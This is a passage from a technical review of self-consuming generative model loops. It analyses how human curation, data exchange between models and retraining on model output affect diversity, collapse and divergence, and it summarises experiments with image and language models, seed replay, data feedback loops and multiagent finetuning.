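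Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that such a loop has only one end state if the share of real data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of options a user sees. With four options, the threshold is 75%. Two copies with the same users and real data would then converge to the same end state from any starting point. In the limit of many options, any fixed share of real data is enough if the data include some of the highest-rated outputs. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether there is only one end state when K is finite and the share of real data is smaller than (K − 1)/K.

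### Two groups with opposite favourites

So far, everyone has agreed on what is good. Now let the bank and the studio use one model together, with each group making half of the picks. The studio's programmers give A an $e^r$ of 2 and everything else 1, while the bank's programmers do the same for C. Applying the many-candidates rule to each group separately and averaging the results gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{Z_1} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{Z_2}\right),$$

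where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the averages of each group's $e^r$ over the current outputs. From the same start as before, B falls below 5% after nine rounds. Once B is negligible, only A's share a matters, and it changes according to

$$a' = \frac{a}{1+a} + \frac{a}{2(2-a)}.$$

If a is 50%, it stays there. If a is 40%, it rises to 41.1% in the next round, and if it is 60%, it falls to 58.9%. Each round removes about a ninth of a small imbalance, so the balance between the two modes is stable.

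The balance is stable because each group makes half of the picks, however rare its favourite is. When short comments are scarce, the studio's picks greatly boost the few that remain. With 100 picks per round, A's share would still fluctuate by about 10 percentage points around 50%, but the pull back towards 50% would make it very unlikely that either mode disappears.

Groups of unequal size get unequal results. If a fraction q of the picks come from people who prefer A, and each group's $e^r$ is s for its favourite and 1 for the alternative, A's share settles at

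$$a^* = \frac{q(s+1)-1}{s-1},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With s = 2, a group that makes 60% of the picks gets its favourite in 80% of outputs, and a group with a third or less loses its favourite altogether. Stronger preferences protect minorities. With s = 10, the 60% group gets 62%, and a minority keeps some of its favourite if it makes more than about 9% of the picks.

A compromise that both groups like can also prevent the split. If both groups gave medium comments an $e^r$ of 1.6, B would beat the 1.5 that each group gives on average to an even mixture of A and C. B would take over and the two groups would share a single mode, whereas at 1.4 it would disappear.

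Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove a more general version for two preferences and many possible outputs. They assume that outputs that are neither group's favourite lose share in every round, so no compromise output can succeed. If each group also likes the other's favourites much less than its own, both modes survive, and their shares approach the groups' shares of the picks. The proof does not cover preferences as mild as s = 2, but the direct calculation shows that the balance exists there too.

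In the extreme case, where neither group ever picks the other's favourite, Falahati and colleagues show that the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's weight. Here the product is $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest when $a = q$, so outputs are divided between the groups in proportion to their weights. But users who can't tell the model which style they want will often get the wrong one.

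### When different tastes don't preserve both modes

Variety among users is not enough to keep two modes. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, how much a user likes each option varies randomly and independently of the other options. The loop then depends only on an average utility Q(x), the mean of $e^r$ including this variation. As with a single taste, the long-run result is the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest Q.

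Whether both outputs survive a small change in reward depends on whether each person's tastes are consistent, as they are in the two-group case. Suppose half of all reactions to A have an $e^r$ of 2 and half have 1, and likewise for C. If the reactions are independent, both outputs average 1.5 and tie, but nothing restores the balance if it shifts. Raising the higher value for A from 2 to 2.1 makes its average 1.55, and C eventually disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove that the averaged loop without real data is unstable to small changes in reward in this sense. If the same people consistently prefer A and the others consistently prefer C, the same change only moves A's share from 50% to about 55%.

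The order of selection also matters. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) considers a model whose owner filters outputs before the public chooses which to share. If the owner and the public have any favourites in common, only those survive. Otherwise, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only selects among them.

That last result depends on the simplifying assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If the next model trained only on outputs that had passed both filters, the two values of $e^r$ would multiply. With values of 2 and 1 for A, 1 and 2 for C, and 1.45 from both sides for B, the products would be 2, 2 and about 2.1, so B, the compromise both sides accept, would win. If the two sides instead made separate picks from the same outputs, B would disappear, because 1.45 is below the average of 1.5 for A and C. Separate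 picks can therefore preserve outputs that only one side likes.

*The Alignment Game* also contains an impossibility theorem, under which no loop of this kind can at once keep both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every start. The theorem seems to hold only for filters in sequence, because the model shared by the bank and the studio meets all three conditions. With A and C as the only outputs, it reaches an even split between them from any start that includes both.

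### Preferences that follow the model

Users may also come to like what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that in each round preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the model's average output. If the model trains only on users' picks, it can end up producing any one output exclusively. An output takes over completely if it has a large enough early lead in both the model and users' preferences. Two copies in which different outputs start with such a lead will therefore settle on different outputs.

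In the main experiment, an image model generated 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 classes in each round and trained on 5,000 picks by simulated users. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. A small language model that wrote news items behaved similarly, and sports made up over 90% of its items after ten rounds. When 90% of the images in each training set were real, the classes stayed close to even under both initial preferences.

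These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes because, with β at 0.01, preferences could move at most about 18% of the way to a new target in 20 rounds. The experiment mainly compares selection under two different, nearly fixed tastes. The results do suggest that real data works under much weaker conditions than the proof requires. For the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single end state only if less than about one part in ten billion of the training data is synthetic.

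Wei and colleagues leave open whether several user groups sharing one model would keep their separate preferences. Their proposed equations imply that they would not if all groups adapt at the same rate. Since every group moves towards the same average output, the difference between any two groups shrinks by a fraction β per round. At β = 0.01, it halves in about 69 rounds. The stable balance between the bank's and the studio's favourites would then weaken, and eventually both groups would follow whichever style happened to lead. If each group had its own copy of the model, it would follow that copy, and the groups' tastes could move further apart.

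### Models that train on each other's output

Separate copies rarely stay completely isolated, because model output spreads across the internet and developers often train one model on another's answers. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent such a system as a graph whose nodes are models. An arrow from model j to model i means that i trains on j's output, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of i's synthetic data that comes from j. Model i uses $\lambda_i$ units of synthetic data for every unit of its own real data.

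The simplest case has two models whose real data have means of −1 and +1. Each model trains on its own real data and on the other's output, with weight λ. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of their outputs, the system stops changing when

$$m_1 = \frac{-1 + \lambda m_2}{1+\lambda}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{1 + \lambda m_1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The solution is

$$m_1 = -\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{1}{1+2\lambda}.$$

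At λ = 1, where half of the training data is synthetic, the models' means settle at −1/3 and +1/3, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 2/3. If each model reused only its own output, the means would stay at −1 and +1.

The gap between the models oscillates on the way to this result. After one round at λ = 1, both models have a mean of 0, because each has trained on equal amounts of data from the two sides. The gap widens to 1 in the next round, narrows to 0.5, and continues to alternate around 2/3. Anyone who compared the models only after the first round would wrongly conclude that they had merged permanently.

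If a fraction x of each model's synthetic data comes from the other model and the rest is its own, the final gap is 2/(1 + 2xλ).

| Synthetic share of training data | Own output only | 10% of synthetic data from the other model | All synthetic data from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (λ = 1) | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% (λ = 9) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

A little exchange therefore has a small effect when real data is plentiful and a large one when it is scarce.

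Models with these means can produce different kinds of outputs. If each model can only represent a single bell curve, its outputs will be centred on −1/3 or +1/3. A more flexible model can learn the whole mixture in its training data. At λ = 1, two thirds of its outputs would resemble its own real data and one third would resemble the other model's. If the real data are tightly clustered, almost none of these outputs will be near ±1/3. Two outputs from the same model would be of different kinds 44% of the time, compared with 56% for outputs from different models. The exchange has turned most of the difference between lineages into two modes within each model.

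### Larger networks and stability

For larger networks, Wei and colleagues prove that exchange acts as a smoothing operation on the differences between models. If all links have equal weight in both directions and every model uses the same λ, then

$$D_{\text{out}} \le \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}.$$

Here $D_{\text{data}}$ is the variance between the averages of the models' real data, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the variance between the averages of their outputs. $\mu_2$ measures how well connected the network is. In the two-model example it is 2, which gives the same result as before. It is close to 0 if the network has two communities with few links between them. The models in each community can then become alike while the communities remain different, so partial exchange can turn many distinct models into a few distinct groups.

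This formula assumes that the models reproduce their training mixtures correctly on average and that the system reaches a resting point. Whether it returns to that point after a small disturbance depends on the condition

$$\rho(D) < 1, \qquad D_{ij} = g_i w_{ij}, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i M_i}{\alpha_i - s_i c_i}.$$

The gain $g_i$ measures how strongly model i amplifies small changes in the synthetic data it receives. It rises with $s_i$, the synthetic share of the model's training data, and with $M_i$, the model's sensitivity to changes in its suppliers. It falls with $\alpha_i$, which measures how firmly the real data determine the model's parameters. The term $c_i$ corrects for the distance between the model's real data and its suppliers' output, and the proof requires $c_i < \alpha_i$. The spectral radius ρ(D) combines all gains and links into one number, an upper limit on the long-run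 factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied each round.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails if the factors around any closed loop of models multiply to 1 or more, so one such loop is enough to lose the guarantee.

Exchanging data can also stabilise a weak model. Wei and colleagues calculated a four-model example in which one model was 1.8 times as sensitive as the others. When half the data was synthetic, disturbances shrank by 10% per round if the models were isolated, but by 40% if they all exchanged data. The isolated system became unstable once synthetic data exceeded 56% of the total, compared with 83% for the fully connected system.

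### Tests with image models and eight clusters

Wei and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. The full dataset had eight small clusters, evenly spaced on a circle. Four generative models of three different types started with different sets of clusters as their real data. In each round, every model trained on 10,000 points, some real and some synthetic. They measured diversity as the average distance between each model's mean output and the mean output of all models, and averaged the results over three runs.

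More synthetic data generally made the models more alike, most rapidly in the densely connected network. But a high share of synthetic data could make nearly isolated models more different, because each collapsed in its own way, as expected from drift. These results varied greatly between runs. The generative adversarial network was less stable than the other model types. When it was part of a strong loop, its errors spread to the other models and raised the measured diversity of the whole system.

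The second test used four pretrained image models and CIFAR-10. One model had real images from all ten classes, while the others had only cats and deer, only dogs and frogs, or only horses, ships and trucks. The researchers compared the average features of the models' images over successive rounds of retraining. As in the first test, more synthetic data and denser connections reduced diversity, except among the isolated models. The differences between those models came more from unstable training than from useful specialisation.

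Both tests support the direction the theory predicts, though the CIFAR-10 results come from a single run per setting. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the measures of diversity can't distinguish specialised models from models that have failed in different ways. The measures also compare averages, so they can miss differences between models whose outputs have similar means but different modes.

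### Selection and exchange together

When users also select outputs, exchanging data between models can affect quality in unexpected ways. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models, such as an image generator and a captioning model, that train on real data, each other's output and outputs that users selected. If both models use enough real data, the pair converges to a single stable state, so chance differences early on can't cause a lasting split.

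In that state, however, more selection by users of one model can make its outputs match their preferences less well. The selected outputs change the second model, whose outputs then change the first, and this indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. For instance, users might favour striking images that are hard to describe. Training on those images might make the captions worse, which might in turn lower the quality of later images. Zhang and colleagues find that such interactions can weaken, strengthen or reverse the benefit of selection for either model.

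Selection can keep two models different even when they exchange data. For example, the bank and the studio could have separate copies, with no real data and only short and long comments. The studio's users prefer short comments and the bank's prefer long ones, and each group gives its favourite an $e^r$ of 2 and the alternative 1. Without exchange, each copy would end up producing only its users' favourite. If each copy instead takes 10% of its training data from the other group's picks, the studio's copy settles at 82% short comments and the bank's at 18%. Without selection, the same exchange would reduce the gap between the copies by a fifth in every round until they were practically identical.

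## Experiments: retraining on model output

In theory, a model that trains on its own output loses variety, and separate lineages can diverge as they do. Experiments have confirmed the loss many times but provide much less evidence about the divergence, because most measure how much variety remains within a lineage and few measure the distance between lineages. Researchers usually repeat a run only to put error bars on an average. The language models in the main experiments below are also small, with about 0.1 to 7 billion parameters.

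### Image models: modes that vanish and modes that merge

Gilestro retrained an image generator on handwritten digits. Ten digits in three stroke thicknesses made 30 kinds of image, some of them rare. In each generation, a fresh copy of the generator trained only on digits the previous copy had drawn, and a separate classifier counted the kinds the new copy still produced. The count fell from 30 to 1 within 15 generations. When about 10% of each training set was real digits, all 30 kinds survived. Gilestro ran the experiment four times.

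This generator needed about twice as large a share of real data as the idealised drift simulation, because it is biased towards common outputs. That bias should also make separate runs end on the same few kinds of digit more often than pure drift would. Counting the surviving kinds can't test this, because two runs that each end with one kind have the same count whether or not they kept the same kind.

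Counting surviving items can also hide a loss, because a model can keep every mode and still produce them in the wrong proportions. For Gilestro's text-like sequence models, which spread probability onto unseen items, the count overstated how healthy the models were.

Modes can also merge. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grid of 25 small clusters of points. A diffusion model starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards likely data. Between two clusters, the correct direction of movement changes abruptly, but the network learns a smooth transition, so a few samples end up in the gap. The next generation trains on those samples as if they were real and puts more points there. By generation 20, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. When the researchers replaced the learned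 directions with the correct ones, no samples landed in the gaps, which supports this explanation.

In-between samples appeared only between modes that were nearest neighbours, and there were fewer of them when Aithal and colleagues moved two clusters further apart. These samples tend to keep shifting late in the generation process, so the researchers could filter them out by discarding the most unstable samples. This removed 96% of the in-between samples while keeping 95% of the good ones. Over repeated retraining, fewer in-between samples accumulated with this filter than when the researchers discarded samples at random.

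The unfiltered loop did not meet the test for a split between modes, because the model added outputs between the modes in every generation, which closed the gaps.

### One end state or several

In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) ask whether a loop has one end state. They describe each loop as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. An "ergodic" chain approaches the same long-run distribution wherever it starts.

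One study treats its retraining loops with diffusion models as ergodic. A loop counts as settled when the images' distance from the previous generation and their distance from the original data both level off. This levelling off occurred when the model was given class labels and retrained from scratch in each generation. Handwritten digits remained recognisable but turned into repetitive templates. Photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds lost most of their recognisable content within five rounds and became simple textures or blobs of colour. Without labels, the digit model was still drifting after 100 generations.

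When these distances level off, that run has mostly stopped changing, but another run might stop somewhere else, as in the simple token model. Even a loop that is ergodic in principle might stay near one of several states for far longer than 100 generations. A stronger test would start several chains from different data, with different random seeds, and compare where they end. Vats and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed from one generation to the next.

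Vats and colleagues' clearest case of several end states came from CycleGAN, a pair of image networks, one of which turns horses into zebras and the other zebras into horses. They passed images back and forth between the two for 200 rounds. The images settled into different patterns of texture and stripes, depending on the original image and on whether it showed a horse or a zebra. The process adds no random noise, so an image that has settled into a pattern stays there. The networks were not retrained, so this was not a feedback loop between data and models.

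### Filters in a small language model

The choice of filter can matter more than the lack of real data. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. In each of ten generations, Le fine-tuned the original pretrained weights on 4,000 short passages. The first generation's passages came from Wikipedia, and each later generation's came from the previous generation's model. The table shows how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) remained in the training text at the end, averaged over five runs.

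| Training text | Rare words remaining, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Model output, unfiltered | 59% |
| Random half of the model output | 57% |
| Likeliest half of the model output | 5% |
| 10% fresh human text, rest model output | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text, rest model output | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text, rest model output | 89% |

One filter kept the half of the samples to which the model gave the highest probability, and the other kept a random half. The first filter made the model's own text much more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 under the random filter. Both filters kept the same number of samples, so the difference came from which samples they kept.

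Le tried more filters on a simpler model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, this model kept 20% of its rare words without a filter and 24% when it trained on its most likely output. This filter may have had little effect because the model's likelihoods ranked whole passages too weakly. When a separate model trained on human text chose the most likely passages, only 2% of the rare words survived. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, but it left the model worse at predicting human text than no filter did, because it also preserved the errors around those words.

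None of these figures shows whether separate runs keep the same rare words. That could depend on the judge. A shared outside judge should push two lineages in the same direction, whereas lineages that judge their own output could amplify a small early difference between them.

### Starting again or building on the last model

Le also calculated what share of rare words would survive if drift were the only cause of loss. For the simple word model, this prediction was correct to within three percentage points in every generation. For OPT-125m without fresh text, the prediction was 33%, but 59% survived, probably because every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which still contained words that had disappeared from the training text.

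Restarting each generation from the same weights should limit how far apart separate lineages move, as should a steady supply of real data. Many of the experiments in this section restart this way, so they may underestimate how far lineages separate when each model builds on the previous one.

Le compared the two methods by training OPT-125m on abstracts of computer science papers written after its pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Models that restarted soon stopped getting worse at predicting rare words. Models that inherited the previous generation's weights did worse and were still getting worse when the experiment ended.

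Inheritance had the opposite effect in a second experiment, in which the models learned where 2,000 fictional people lived. Again, 30% of the text was fresh. When nobody moved, the inheriting models gave the right city for 65% of the people and the restarting models for only 19%. When 40% of the people moved in every generation, those figures fell to 28% and 12%. The inheriting models also gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarting models. Inherited weights preserved outdated facts as well as current ones, so two lineages that received fresh data at different times could give different answers that had each once been correct.

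### Comparisons with cultural evolution

Le took the distinction between lost and outdated knowledge from research on human culture. People in a small population may lose a skill because each learner copies it imperfectly. Even a skill that is copied perfectly can become useless when the world changes. Le argues that retrained models have both problems, and that the two problems require different explanations.

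Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, use a related theory called iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output. Over time, the output comes to reflect the biases that all the learners share. In one human experiment they cite, chains of people learned how one quantity depended on another, and within four generations the chains converged on a rising straight line, whatever data they started with. This suggests that lineages with the same base model should become similar, while lineages with different base models could separate.

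Guo and colleagues tested the theory on two language models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran each condition five times for ten generations, with 50,000 new passages per generation, and started each generation's training from the base model. One of their measures was "compositionality", here meaning how closely similarities in meaning between sentences match similarities in their grammatical form.

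When training started from ordinary text and used no filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To test whether the early rise came only from removing irregularities in the original text, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial text that had none. Compositionality still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

The two starting texts led to nearly the same final compositionality score. This fits the idea that the shared base model determines the end state, but two very different bodies of text can have the same score. Directly comparing the final models' outputs would give better evidence.

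In these experiments, one filter kept a random 70% of the passages, and another used a larger model to keep the best 70%. The larger model judged whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Only this second filter sustained compositionality. It favored text that was useful to a reader, unlike Le's filter, which favored typical text by keeping the likeliest half. Guo and colleagues argue that language needs some pressure to communicate, because pressure to be easy to learn eventually makes it degenerate.

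### Replayed random seeds

Some rapid losses of variety come from the software that generates the text. A program that restarts from the same "seed" produces exactly the same random numbers. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies what happens when every generation of a self-training loop uses the same seed.

The experiments used vLLM, a program for running language models, to generate text. At each position in a text, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If an operator sets one seed for a whole batch, all texts in the batch get the same random numbers at the same positions. A token with a small random number at one position then appears there in many unrelated texts.

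If the token has probability p and its draw is x, the share of texts that contain it at that position is roughly

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

For example, a token with a probability of 10% and a draw of 0.05 appears in about 64% of the texts. Suppose retraining moves its probability halfway towards that figure, to 37%. If the next generation repeats the draw, the token appears in about 92% of the texts. With a new draw, it would appear in 37% on average, so its share would not systematically keep growing.

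Liu and Han compared four ways of setting seeds in two models, with about 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. They measured variety as the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique, which was at least 98% at the start.

| Seed setting | StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations | StableLM-3B after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all texts, repeated every generation | 15.2% | 5.1% |
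| One seed for all texts, new every generation | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| A separate seed for each text, repeated every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| A separate seed for each text, new every generation | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The rapid loss of variety therefore occurred only when draws were both shared within the batch and repeated across generations. With such draws, variety in seven models from five families fell to between 4.5% and 38%.

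The draws also determined which phrase took over. In one chain, the phrase that took over was in none of the prompts, nor in the original model's output when each text had its own seed. The shared draws put it into two texts in the first batch, and three generations later it was in all of them. Two identical copies of the model with different fixed seeds would therefore probably end up with different phrases. Repeating the run with the same seed would produce the same phrase, which might lead an experimenter to wrongly conclude that the result was inevitable.

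Replaying a seed can temporarily divide the output of a single model. Liu and Han replayed a seed for 30% of the texts and gave the rest independent seeds. After three generations, the phrase "La County Public Access" appeared in 43% of the smaller model's replayed-seed texts and in none of its other texts. In the larger model, the texts with independent seeds lost variety about two generations after the others, once the repeated phrases had become common in the training data.

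Changing the seeds later does not fully undo the damage. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed after three generations of replay, the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. Sampling at a lower temperature of 0.7 prevented the problem entirely.

Shared seeds may have affected earlier research too. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a loop with the model Gemma-2-27B. Three quarters of one generation consisted of texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, which is consistent with a batch of 64 requests sharing draws. This doesn't show how much the duplication changed that study's results, but a very fast collapse in an experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with independent draws. When Liu and Han used independent seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly, while the other three became incoherent even though their word sequences remained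 varied.

### When an initial imbalance grows

A loop can also amplify differences in the original data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of health workers in which nothing indicates whether a person is a nurse or a doctor. If two thirds of the training labels say "nurse", a model that always chooses the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. A model that samples from its probabilities will use that label two thirds of the time, which preserves the original proportions.

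In their setup, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to all the earlier data. Suppose a model's imbalance never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ. If the training data end up with an excess of b over human labels, the model's labels have an excess of at most b + δ. These make up a fraction k/(m + k) of the new data, so at the limit

$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta), \qquad b+\delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

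The model's excess is therefore at most 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new data, and at most 2δ if it labels half.

When δ is small, the loop can remain stable for a long time. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on data that was half dog pictures. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Although the classifier always chose its top label, its answers across many uncertain images roughly matched the original proportions.

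A second experiment was much less stable. It used a dataset of people doing everyday activities, restricted to activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels were female. On average, about 70% of the labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" for 90% of these pictures. With δ at about 20 percentage points, the formula gives no useful limit, since even doubling δ would take the share above 100%. After 16 rounds, the share reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new data and 95% when it labelled half.

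For activities with mostly male labels, the model predicted "male" more and more often. Its predictions for the two sets of activities therefore moved apart within the same model, even though each round added new human labels. Separate copies of the model should not diverge much in such a case, because the same initial imbalance pushes them in the same direction.

The way a language model chooses words has a similar effect. Taori and Hashimoto retrained a small GPT-2 model for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive passages. The average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled from its likely next words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data made beam search almost as stable as sampling, but the model became much worse at predicting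 new text.

### Several models sharing a pool

Researchers have also retrained groups of models on each other's output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' outputs, then divided them equally among the copies again. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each copy received less text when there were more copies.

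The models were judged by how well they predicted human-written text. A single model did best on average over the first two or three rounds, depending on the type of model, but then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four copies did best on average. The group of 16 started badly because each copy had so little data, then improved. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, 16 copies had the best average over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of copies.

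Hodel and West suggest that a model's output can be useful to another model even if it contains little new information for the model that wrote it. They also argue that once the data become poor, training on less of them does less harm. The main experiment used beam search, which may have contributed to the single model's decline, but random sampling improved that model's results only slightly.

Despite the paper's title, this experiment provides little evidence about whether the models stay different. Hodel and West measure diversity by the number of models, not by the distance between their outputs. After the first round, every copy trains on a random share of the same mixture, which should tend to make the copies more alike. The experiment is better evidence that exchanging data can slow a loss of quality.

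Liu and Han did measure distances in their second study, *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026). They used eight different language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each of five generations, all eight started again from their own base weights and trained on the same pool of 2,100 texts. In the basic version, each model wrote an eighth of the pool. In other versions, a model called Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90% of it.

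To compare the models' styles, Liu and Han used another network to convert each text into a list of numbers. They averaged these for each model and calculated distances between the averages. With equal shares, the eight models moved as a group, ending an average of 0.083 from where they had started, while the average distance between them never exceeded 0.011. When they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, corresponding models in the two runs ended only 0.0008 apart.

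Part of this result depends on the choice of network. The distance between the eight models stayed roughly constant when measured with the first network, but fell from 0.101 to 0.021 with another that gives more weight to meaning. The models appeared to move in similar directions with both networks, but only the second set of measurements suggested that they were also becoming much more alike.

The lineages changed in the same direction largely because they shared the same settings for generating text. Over five generations, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The settings penalised words that had already appeared in a text, which affects these common words most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the base models used these words more often, at 302 per thousand, and the rate rose over the next four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves.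 A shared setting can therefore push all lineages the same way and outweigh the random differences between them.

Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, it mainly slowed the changes already happening and did not pull the other models towards its own style. After five generations, the group was about two and a half generations behind a comparable group with equal shares. This delay accounted for 72% of the distance between the two groups beyond normal random variation in one run, and 64% in the other. The rest came from a change of direction. Anyone who compared the groups only at generation five could easily conclude that they had split, when they were at different points on a similar path.

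The effect also depended on which model dominated. The group fell behind by about one generation when Phi-2 wrote half of the pool, but did not slow down when Qwen3-1.7B did. Fresh human text slowed the changes without altering their direction much. Liu and Han suggest that models may converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence can build up, for example because each generation inherits the previous one's weights.

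## Experiments: copies that specialise and become incompatible

Models that train on a shared pool of outputs tend to change in similar ways, while copies that each train on their own outputs can stay different. Some researchers encourage these differences because a varied group of models can solve problems that a single model gets wrong.

### Copies that debate

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, made six copies of one language model. Three were "generation agents", which write first answers, and three were "critics", which revise them. In each round of training, the copies worked through 500 questions without an answer key:

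1. Each generation agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each critic receives one of these answers, along with a summary of the others, and writes a revised answer.
3. The majority answer among the critics counts as correct.
4. Each generation agent trains on those of its own first answers that match the majority.
5. Each critic trains on the debates in which it ended up with the majority answer. Some of these debates began with a wrong answer and some with a right one.

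Suppose the first answers are 12, 12 and 15, and all three critics settle on 12. The first two generation agents train on their own solutions. The third gets no training data from this question, but the third critic trains on its correction of 15 to 12.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for two small models. In the third row, one model trained on all the successful answers and then debated with copies of itself.

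| Method | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Debate without training | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Debate after one round of training on shared data | 56.8% | 19.2% |
| Debate after one round of training on separate data | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Debate after five rounds of training on separate data | 66.0% | 28.2% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so separating the data shows no clear benefit for Phi-3 after one round. The benefit appears in later rounds, when the model with shared data got worse while the separately trained copies kept improving through the fifth.

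The copies also remained different from one another. Over the rounds, each critic assigned lower and lower probability to the other critics' answers, while a measure based on text similarity stayed roughly constant. When the copies shared data, similarity rose sharply. Just telling the copies that they had different roles didn't have the same benefit. With LLaMA-3, accuracy was 50.8% with unique labels in the prompt, 51.6% with ordinary debate and 57.4% after one round of separate training.

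These measures suggest a split between lineages but don't establish one, because they compare answers from different copies without comparing two answers from the same copy. The majority vote also limits how far the copies can separate, since a solution enters the training data only if its final answer matches the majority's. The copies can therefore develop different methods but not very different conclusions. If most of them make the same mistake, the vote will reinforce it.

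### When chance assigns the roles

Subramaniam and colleagues also offer a simple model of how identical copies could specialise. Each copy has skills $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ in three topics, all starting at one third. It trains on the questions it gets right, so each skill grows in proportion to its current level:

$$S_i' = S_i\left(1 + \frac{S_i}{S_A+S_B+S_C}\right).$$

The skills are then rescaled to add up to 100%, because a model's capacity is limited. If one skill rises to 36% by chance and the others are at 32%, it reaches 51% after eight rounds and 94% after 15.

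This process ensures that each copy specialises, but it does not ensure diversity across models, as Subramaniam and colleagues conclude it does. If three copies each specialise independently in one of three equally likely topics, the chance that all three topics are different is 3!/27, or 22%, and the chance that all three are the same is 11%. A reliable division of labour requires something that makes a copy less likely to specialise in a topic once another copy has done so.

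Competition can make learners specialise. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, simulated eight learners that made predictions from real data on subjects such as weather, traffic and commodity prices. Each dataset had four to six conditions, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. In every round, each learner chose one of five prediction methods, and only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs about which method worked in those conditions.

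Li measured specialisation with an index that is 0 if a learner's record of wins is spread evenly over all conditions and 1 if it is concentrated in one. After 500 rounds, the average across six datasets was 0.33, compared with 0.13 when learners chose their methods at random. The average was 0.75 when learners also received a bonus for success in the conditions where they had won most often.

Li concludes that competition alone is enough to cause specialisation. The results support a modest effect, ranging from 0.26 for solar radiation to 0.50 for air quality, but most of the specialisation in the main experiment depended on the bonus. Without the bonus, a learner's record of wins did not affect what it did next, and it could gain an advantage only by improving its choice of method in conditions where it had already won.

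The varied population's predictions were 26.5% better than those of a population in which every learner used the single best method. A single learner that switched methods with the conditions might have done as well, and Li lists this comparison as missing. The learners were also much simpler than neural networks, since they only chose among fixed methods. The experiment suggests how a winner-takes-all rule could separate copies of a language model, but language models can improve at many tasks at once, which would weaken the pressure to specialise.

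### Experts inside one network

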